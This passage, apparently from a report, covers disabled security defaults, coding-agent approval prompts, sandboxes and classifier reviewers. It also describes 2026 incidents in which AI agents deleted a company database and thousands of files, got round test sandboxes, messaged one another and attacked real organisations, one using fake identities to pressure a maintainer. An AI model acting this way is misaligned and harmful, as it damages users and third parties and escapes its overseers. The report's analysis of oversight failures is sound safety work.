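The main concern was that the filter would break programs. Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-2413* (2021), warns that the filter may block a system call that a program needs, which can make the program stop or lose features. It tells administrators to try their programs with the filter in a test environment, then turn it on one machine at a time. If a program fails, they can write a custom filter for it or exempt it. An exemption can apply to a single container and leave the filter on for the one beside it.

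The option became stable in version 1.27, in 2023, but administrators still had to turn it on. In Kubernetes' *Kubelet option to enable seccomp by default*, a developer asked whether the project would make the filter "literally" the default. The reply was "unfortunately not", because the change could break existing programs when people upgraded. Operators of Gardener, a tool that manages Kubernetes clusters, still have to set the option themselves, according to its *Default Seccomp Profile* documentation.

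That objection is strong for existing clusters, where an upgrade could stop programs that companies depend on, but weaker for new ones, which have nothing running yet. The openSUSE developers avoided the same problem with SELinux by changing the default only for new installations.

Speed was a smaller concern. The design document described the overhead of checking system calls as very low, although a draft Kubernetes release note warned that filters could slow programs down. Much of that slowdown probably came from the Spectre fixes that Linux applied automatically to filtered programs before version 5.16. The design document proposed telling users about several workarounds, including turning off the filter or, on certain kernels, the Spectre fixes. Another option was to update the kernel and runc, the program that starts containers. Updating is the better choice because the user keeps the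 filter.

### Microsoft's advice to gamers

A Windows protection called memory integrity checks code before it can run in the main Windows kernel. It uses the processor's support for virtual machines to keep the check separate from that kernel, so an attacker who gets into the kernel can't easily switch the check off. The check matters most for drivers, which are programs that control hardware and have nearly unlimited access to the computer. Memory integrity helps ensure that drivers carry a trusted signature and helps stop attackers from inserting their own code.

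Microsoft turns memory integrity on by default on new Windows 11 computers, citing its responsibility to protect more than a billion Windows users. But WinBuzzer's *Windows 11 Gaming Can Be Improved by Disabling Certain Security Features* (2022) reported that in October 2022 Microsoft also published instructions for turning it off. Microsoft's tests and feedback from users had shown that memory integrity and the Virtual Machine Platform, which provides virtual machine services, could slow games on some computers. Microsoft said gamers could turn both off while playing and back on afterwards, but warned that a computer without them might be vulnerable.

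Few people are likely to follow the advice to turn protection back on after playing. Changing either setting may require a restart, so someone who plays every evening might have to restart the computer twice a day to stay protected the rest of the time. Leaving the protection off is easier, and Microsoft's instructions don't include an automatic way to restore it.

The gain in speed can be small. HotHardware's *Gamers, Here’s How To Optimize Gaming Performance On Windows 11* reports that the game *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* ran about 5 frames per second faster on average with both features off. That would be a gain of about 8% for a game running at 60 frames per second, which some players might notice, and 2.5% at 200 frames per second. The test covered only one game, and because it turned off both features together, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from memory integrity.

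Microsoft at least leaves the decision to the owner, and the risk may be acceptable on a computer used only for games. But many people also use their gaming computer for banking and work, which a malicious driver could affect too.

### Anti-cheat systems that require protection

Since 2025, several game companies have refused players whose computers lack certain protections, in order to stop cheating. A cheat program may read the game's memory to show a player where opponents are hiding. Cheat makers try to run these programs as drivers or load them before Windows starts, because anti-cheat software then has trouble finding them. Some cheaters use a plug-in card that reads the computer's memory without running any software on the computer.

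The companies rely on four protections:

- Secure Boot checks that software loaded at startup has a trusted signature.
- TPM 2.0 is a security chip that records what loaded at startup and signs a report of it.
- IOMMU limits which parts of memory plug-in devices can read.
- VBS, or virtualization-based security, is the Windows technology behind memory integrity.

FACEIT, which runs competitive matches for games such as Counter-Strike 2, has introduced its rules in stages. It began using IOMMU and VBS for a limited group in April 2025, according to its *How can I check if I need to make any changes*. Under its *CS2 Anti-Cheat Measures*, they apply to players with a skill rating above 3000. For *Fortnite*, Epic Games' *Why do I need to enable TPM and Secure Boot* gives the original tournament rule, and Tom's Hardware's *Epic Games brings Secure Boot and TPM to competitive Fortnite* describes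 its extension about a year later.

| Service or game | Who must comply | From | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fortnite* | Players in tournaments that need account level 350 or higher | 27 February 2025 | TPM 2.0, Secure Boot |
| FACEIT | A limited group of players | April 2025 | IOMMU, VBS |
| FACEIT | All players | 25 November 2025 | TPM 2.0, Secure Boot |
| *Fortnite* | Players in all tournaments | About a year after the first rule | TPM 2.0, Secure Boot, VBS |
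| FACEIT | All players | 14 October 2026 | Windows 11 |

*Battlefield 6* also requires Secure Boot and lists TPM 2.0 among its system requirements, according to The FPS Review.

These rules give players a reason to accept the overhead. FACEIT's *Windows Security Requirements FAQ* says that IOMMU and VBS can slightly reduce performance, particularly on older computers, but that protection against cheats is more important. If FACEIT requires VBS for a player's matches, that player can no longer turn it off to gain a few frames per second. FACEIT's *Known issues with Anti Cheat Requirements* says there is "no way around it" and that players with unsupported hardware must replace it. If a required feature makes a computer unstable, FACEIT advises players to undo the last change, update the computer's built-in software and then turn the features back on one at a time.

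FACEIT's anti-cheat software can also use the TPM's signed report to verify that a player's computer started with trusted software. Microsoft officially requires TPM and Secure Boot support for Windows 11 too, but Tom's Hardware calls those requirements "trivial to bypass".

Dust2.us' *FACEIT announces major anti-cheat update* (2025) reported that about 95% of FACEIT's players already used TPM and Secure Boot before they became compulsory, so the rules changed little for most players. Requiring IOMMU and VBS for everyone would be harder. FACEIT says that some players would have to fix drivers or startup problems and that a small group might need a new computer. It therefore expanded the requirement gradually, and said nobody in the industry was yet enforcing it on all players. Epic applies its rules only to *Fortnite* tournaments.

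FACEIT reports that in three months of the limited rollout it banned more than 200 players for cheating with devices that read memory directly, including 20 whose equipment cost around $4,500. The bans are good evidence that such cheats were a real problem, but they don't show how many other cheaters escaped detection.

The companies are protecting their matches, and any benefit to the player's security is incidental. FACEIT's published requirements don't name memory integrity, for example, so a player may be able to satisfy them with VBS on and memory integrity off. The required protections still help against some malicious software, and players who had little reason to keep them on for their own safety now need them to compete.

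## Approval prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents use sandboxes and approval prompts to prevent harmful actions. Many users have turned off or bypassed the prompts because they interrupted work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI responded with automated review, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

### What the sandbox blocks and when a prompt appears

OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on its sandbox, which by default blocks network access and changes outside the current project. Within those limits, Codex can edit files and run commands without approval. It prompts the user before going beyond them, for example to download a package. OpenAI also keeps a few folders inside the project read-only, including the one that stores the project's version history.

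Anthropic's Claude Code has relied more on prompts. In Manual mode, which was the default until August 2026, it asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Users have to turn on its sandbox separately, and on Windows the sandbox works only if they run Claude Code inside a Linux environment. Sandboxed commands can change files only in the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Users can let sandboxed commands run without prompts.

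| Setting | Sandbox around shell commands | Who approves risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, default | On | The user, when an action would leave the sandbox |
| Codex, Auto-review | On | A second model |
| Codex, prompts off | On, unless the user also turns it off | Nobody, so the agent has to manage inside the sandbox |
| Codex, full access | Off | Nobody |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Off, unless the user turns it on | The user |
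| Claude Code, auto mode | Off, unless the user turns it on | A second model |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Off, unless the user turns it on | Nobody, with a few exceptions |

Suppose an agent cleaning up a project mistakenly tries to run a command that would delete the user's photo folder. Codex's default sandbox blocks the deletion, and Codex must ask the user before retrying outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's Manual mode with the sandbox off, the photos are safe only if the user reads the command and refuses it. In Codex's full-access mode, the command runs without a prompt.

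### What bypass and full-access modes remove

Full access in Codex removes both the sandbox and the prompts. One of the options that turns it on has the alias `--yolo`. Claude Code's bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts but leaves the sandbox as the user set it. But the agent can still rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without approval, unless the user turns on strict sandbox mode.

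Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in containers or virtual machines where the agent can't damage the main system. Users must accept a warning the first time they start a session with the mode enabled. On Linux and macOS, the mode won't start from an administrator account unless Claude Code detects that it is already in a sandbox. Settings files inside a project can't turn the mode on, which stops a downloaded project from doing so. Companies can also block it for all their staff.

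In bypass mode, Claude Code still asks before it deletes certain critical folders, such as the user's home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the deletion and carries on. Users can now turn off this prompt too by starting the program with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic warns that a command to delete the home folder can then run without a prompt. Like Chrome's message about living dangerously, the setting's name is a clear warning, but anyone who reads it also learns how to remove the protection.

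*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently removed Codex's `--full-auto` shortcut and its strict `untrusted` policy, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set. People who want to approve most commands individually therefore have one option fewer, but the sandbox is still on by default and the limits on what commands can reach haven't changed.

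### How often people avoid the prompts

The best usage figures come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026 to explain why it was making automated review the default. The 97% approval rate for individual requests is hard to interpret by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

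Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a job, so they read some of what it submits for approval. But they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to build a feature, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command in a plan.

The settings people chose are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in containers, as Anthropic recommends, but it didn't say how many. It also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure groups people who silenced prompts for one harmless command with people who switched off every prompt.

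Users can also write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be about 24% or about 48%.

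An interpreter, such as Python, runs code from a file or directly from the command line. If a rule allows every command that begins with `python`, the agent can write a script that deletes a folder and run it without an approval prompt. Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing everything.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed all commands beginning with `python`. In Codex, a rule like this lets anything the agent writes in Python run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts. These people worked for the company that makes Codex, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't fully explain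 their choices.

Users seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience with an agent. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share passed 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping the agent when something looked wrong.

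*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. People who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than people who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The percentages may not hold for developers in general, because the researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening.

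### Why people stopped reading the prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that friction leads users to weaken these protections. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's default settings make people wait for permission for ordinary actions, such as loading a web page or running a simple script, and often make long background jobs impossible. Users then switch to full access, write very broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a similar process as "approval fatigue".

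A sandbox could in principle replace most approval prompts, but it also creates friction. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine may stop working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could lead to this. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox was either too strict for ordinary work or too loose to prevent the problem. Sandboxes had blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics chips. The agent would then offer to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turned the sandbox off entirely.

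Independent research supports part of the companies' explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It warns vendors against treating past approvals as proof that the user wants the same decision automated. Someone who sees hundreds of requests, nearly all harmless, may also reasonably stop reading them.

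Even a careful reader often can't tell from a prompt what a command will do, so friction can't be the only problem. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, a standard command for building a program. If the project includes a malicious package, the build can secretly read the user's login keys and change their command-line settings. The prompt shows only `cargo build`, so a user who had fewer prompts to read, and more energy to read this one, still couldn't see the danger.

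### How a second model decides

Anthropic released automated review, called auto mode, as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and opened it to all users in July. In auto mode, most file reading and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model used to decide whether to block them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might hide instructions there. A separate check scans those contents and warns the agent if they look like an attack.

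Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code on their own machine, and the agent tries to delete branches from the company's shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to undo. The example comes from Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes, which also records one agent uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and another attempting to change a production database.

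The review has two stages. A quick check looks at each action and tends to block when in doubt. If it objects, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured the results with the quick check alone and with both stages:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
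| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage eliminated about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic gave up some security for convenience in the system it had built to replace the prompts. It probably had little choice, because many users would presumably go back to bypass mode if the classifier wrongly blocked one action in 12.

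The 17% rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", amounts to about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

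*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an outside test with a similar result. In that test, automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's request when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In its August article, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

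The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full result:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Neither stopped the other 110, about one in ten.

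The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length. The testers' decline is the study's best evidence for approval fatigue, because it shows attention falling as prompts add up. But they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, so long sessions can't explain most of the failures.

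The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are in normal work. The testers had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk, because they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and these testers still missed most of the commands.

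The test was also fairly easy for the classifier because the commands were clearly dangerous and were likely to look out of place in the unrelated jobs where they had been inserted. The 52 overeager actions were harder because the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and went too far, so the 11% miss rate in the experiment is a poor guide to how the classifier handles them. There is also no test of people on the 52 actions to compare with the classifier's 17% miss rate. Anthropic collected some of those actions because an employee had refused them, so a person did better at least some of the time.

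### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Another model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

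This is encouraging, but users chose their own modes, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sample also included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so the percentages don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

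In the Trajectory Labs test of hidden instructions, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because those models had resisted nearly every attack without it. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the rate of successful attacks fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that drop may have come from the sandbox, which Auto-review keeps and full access removes. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

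### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

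Codex would have interrupted people 720 times with manual approval, but it interrupted them three times with Auto-review. Much of this convenience comes from the sandbox, which let nearly 93% of the actions run without review.

In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks of three kinds that used hidden instructions. When the researchers included other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions, the share of attacks denied fell to 90.2%, although they judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

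OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that its staff had approved. This is a useful measure of convenience but a poor measure of safety. OpenAI itself argues that people approve commands carelessly, so the sample may include requests the reviewer should have refused.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. A model deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request look innocent, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

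### A repair for some users and a loss for others

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, and for jobs where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. It called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who read every prompt carefully. In August it began making auto mode the default, and by November interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan unless the user or their company had chosen another mode.

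The new default mostly affects people who had never changed the setting and so were still answering prompts, which they may have been reading. People who had made bypass mode their default, the group Anthropic originally had in mind, keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

For most of that second group, automated review still seems to improve protection. Even if developers are three times as attentive in their own projects as the paid testers were, they would refuse only about 41% of clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode also suspends very broad allow-rules, so Python scripts that used to run unchecked are now reviewed. For developers who read and understand each command, the new default is weaker than the old one, but they can switch back to Manual mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

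The sandbox makes the two companies' versions quite different. If OpenAI's reviewer wrongly approves an action, that action runs outside the sandbox, but the great majority of actions stay inside. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so when a shell command runs with the user's full access, the classifier is often the only check on it outside the agent itself. Turning on the sandbox would add a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox to fit common work before loosening the reviewer's instructions.

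Automated review can also weaken in small steps. In March, Anthropic ended an unattended agent's run if the classifier blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in total. It described the limit as a backstop against an agent that kept pushing for something the user wouldn't want. According to its November documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This is more convenient for people running long jobs overnight but gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

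Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since customers use more of their models when agents run for longer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI's heaviest internal users were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents at once, too much for anyone to answer every prompt. Anthropic says auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the most productive developers adopted it first.

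This interest is a reason to want independent tests, especially of ordinary mistakes in real projects, where almost all the evidence comes from the vendors. It doesn't make the results wrong, though. Anthropic published the 17% figure even though it weakens the company's case, and both companies use automated review themselves. OpenAI (2026) turns it on for its own staff, along with the compulsory sandbox, a list of approved network addresses and narrow exceptions for routine commands, such as viewing a proposed code change.

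### Defaults in other agents

Other coding agents vary a great deal. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six products in a study covering reports up to March 2026. These are four of them:

| Agent | Editing files in the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent | Allowed | Allowed | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside it |
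| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | Asks | Blocked | Off, unless the user turns it on |
| Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor | Asks | Blocked | Off, unless the user turns it on |
| OpenCode, an open-source agent | Allowed | Asks | None |

The two middle columns apply only to each agent's built-in file tools. An agent that can't read a file with those tools may still be able to read it with a shell command. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of gap in 77 of their 290 reports. Gemini CLI's rule about outside files is therefore weaker than it looks when its sandbox is off.

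OpenCode's defaults are nearly the reverse of Codex's. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project and has neither a list of forbidden commands nor a model that judges risk. It is more careful with exceptions. When a user chooses "always allow" for a `git commit` command, OpenCode permits other `git commit` commands but not every `git` command. At the time of the study, OpenCode also had a newer version of its permission system, alongside the old one, that denies actions by default.

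### Damage by agents with too much access

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent then apologised. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted the backups as well.

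A sandbox that only limited changes to local files wouldn't have prevented this. The company needed to keep the key where the agent couldn't read it, or block the agent's network access to the database. Backups that the same key couldn't delete would have made the mistake much less serious.

In another case, from September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of the user's own files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The title of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a program that deletes a folder without checking for junctions can also delete files stored elsewhere. A person who approved the command might well have expected it to affect only one folder.

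Both deletions happened too fast for anyone watching to stop them. This is a problem for experienced users who let the agent run and rely on interrupting it, because they can't interrupt damage that happens faster than they can react.

These cases are part of a larger pattern, though nobody knows how common it is. Of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those, the agent affected something outside the project. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that users couldn't fully recover. People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions, so these figures don't measure the risk of an average session.

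Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible so that agents need to ask for approval less often. Their experimental system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This would suit the many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who wanted agents' work to be reversible before giving agents more freedom. YoloFS would have helped with the 48,000 files, but it couldn't have restored a database on another company's server or taken back a password that an agent had already sent to an attacker.

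## Test and training environments at AI labs in 2026

AI companies also run agents in-house to train new models and test what they can do. Nobody answers approval prompts during these runs, and testers often switch off safeguards that are on for customers. In 2026, agents being tested at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real people and organisations. Some protection was missing in every case, but not always for the same reason.

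### Why testers remove the safeguards

Before a company releases a model, it tries to measure how much damage someone could do by misusing it. A common test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

Anthropic's public models come with classifiers that block this kind of work. When Anthropic later ran those classifiers over the records of three such tests, the instructions alone triggered them, probably because they described an attack. A test with the classifiers on would therefore reveal little about the model's abilities, and the company could underestimate what an attacker might do after getting around them.

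With these safeguards off, safety depends mostly on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this kind of testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In those incidents, the main remaining safeguard besides the sandbox was the models' own safety training.

Hacking tests are also hard to contain because they reward persistence and unexpected ways around obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times. The runs that went wrong at Anthropic each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person couldn't practically watch every step.

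The agents got online in different ways:

| Who ran the tests | Did testers intend internet access? | How agents got it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in environments built by a contractor | No | A misconfiguration left the connection open |
| AISI | Yes | AISI allowed it |
| OpenAI | No | Agents got around the controls |

### An open connection at a contractor

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three, spread over six runs, in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI labs.

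The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install code from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

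In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious as these four.

The open connection looks like a mistake, since neither company could have gained speed or realism from a connection it didn't know about. But it went unnoticed for months because there were few other checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied mostly on one safeguard, a correctly set up test environment, when it needed several. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample could easily miss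 six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

Anthropic suggests that the connection went unchecked because a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk. Saving time is an unlikely reason, because a basic check takes a few minutes and the tests ran for many hours.

The models' training was a weak second layer of protection. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were simulated. In September, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on Claude's own account. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 partway through the recorded run, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

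Telling Claude that it had no internet access may have made things worse, because it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim about the environment that could be false.

### Internet access granted for realism

AISI deliberately gave up the same protection. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

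In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the task against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it, rather than a technical barrier.

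Realism was the main reason for this choice, though convenience may have contributed. Staff could have installed the necessary tools in advance or allowed connections only to certain addresses. AISI already used such detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. An administrator who set `mitigations=off` and forgot about it similarly took on more risk without making a new decision.

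AISI had no monitoring designed for the test. Realism doesn't explain this, because an alarm that alerts staff when an agent contacts a stranger wouldn't make the agent any less capable. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, so an earlier alert might well have prevented most of the damage to AISI's reputation and the trouble for the maintainer.

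### Early warnings at OpenAI

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That figure, from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was far larger than earlier accounts had suggested.

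OpenAI kept its sandbox on and had tested it beforehand, but the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company did run these tests without other protections that customers' agents get, namely the standard instructions, classifiers and automated review.

They also ran without OpenAI's reasoning monitors, which are models that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used these monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might have performed worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the incident.

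OpenAI staff had several chances to act sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company's agents had already taken over some Hugging Face users' accounts that month and probed the site for weaknesses. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents' message board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

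In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it, removed some of the agents' access and let the tests resume. The people leading that response didn't understand the significance of the messages the other team had seen in May. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first observation.

OpenAI presents this mainly as a failure to pass on and act on information, but there is also evidence that its executives were in a hurry. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to say the newest models weren't being properly monitored during testing. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra precautions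 followed, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and takes such concerns seriously.

This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that a lab put speed ahead of a protection. It doesn't prove that the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered the July tests. The staff on call in June may also have misjudged the alert without considering a release date. OpenAI's case therefore seems to combine an unexpected sandbox failure, pressure to keep testing, and poor communication between teams.

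Other companies had similar problems. According to Sabin, Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. 凤凰网 also names Google.

### Training environments that outpaced the checks

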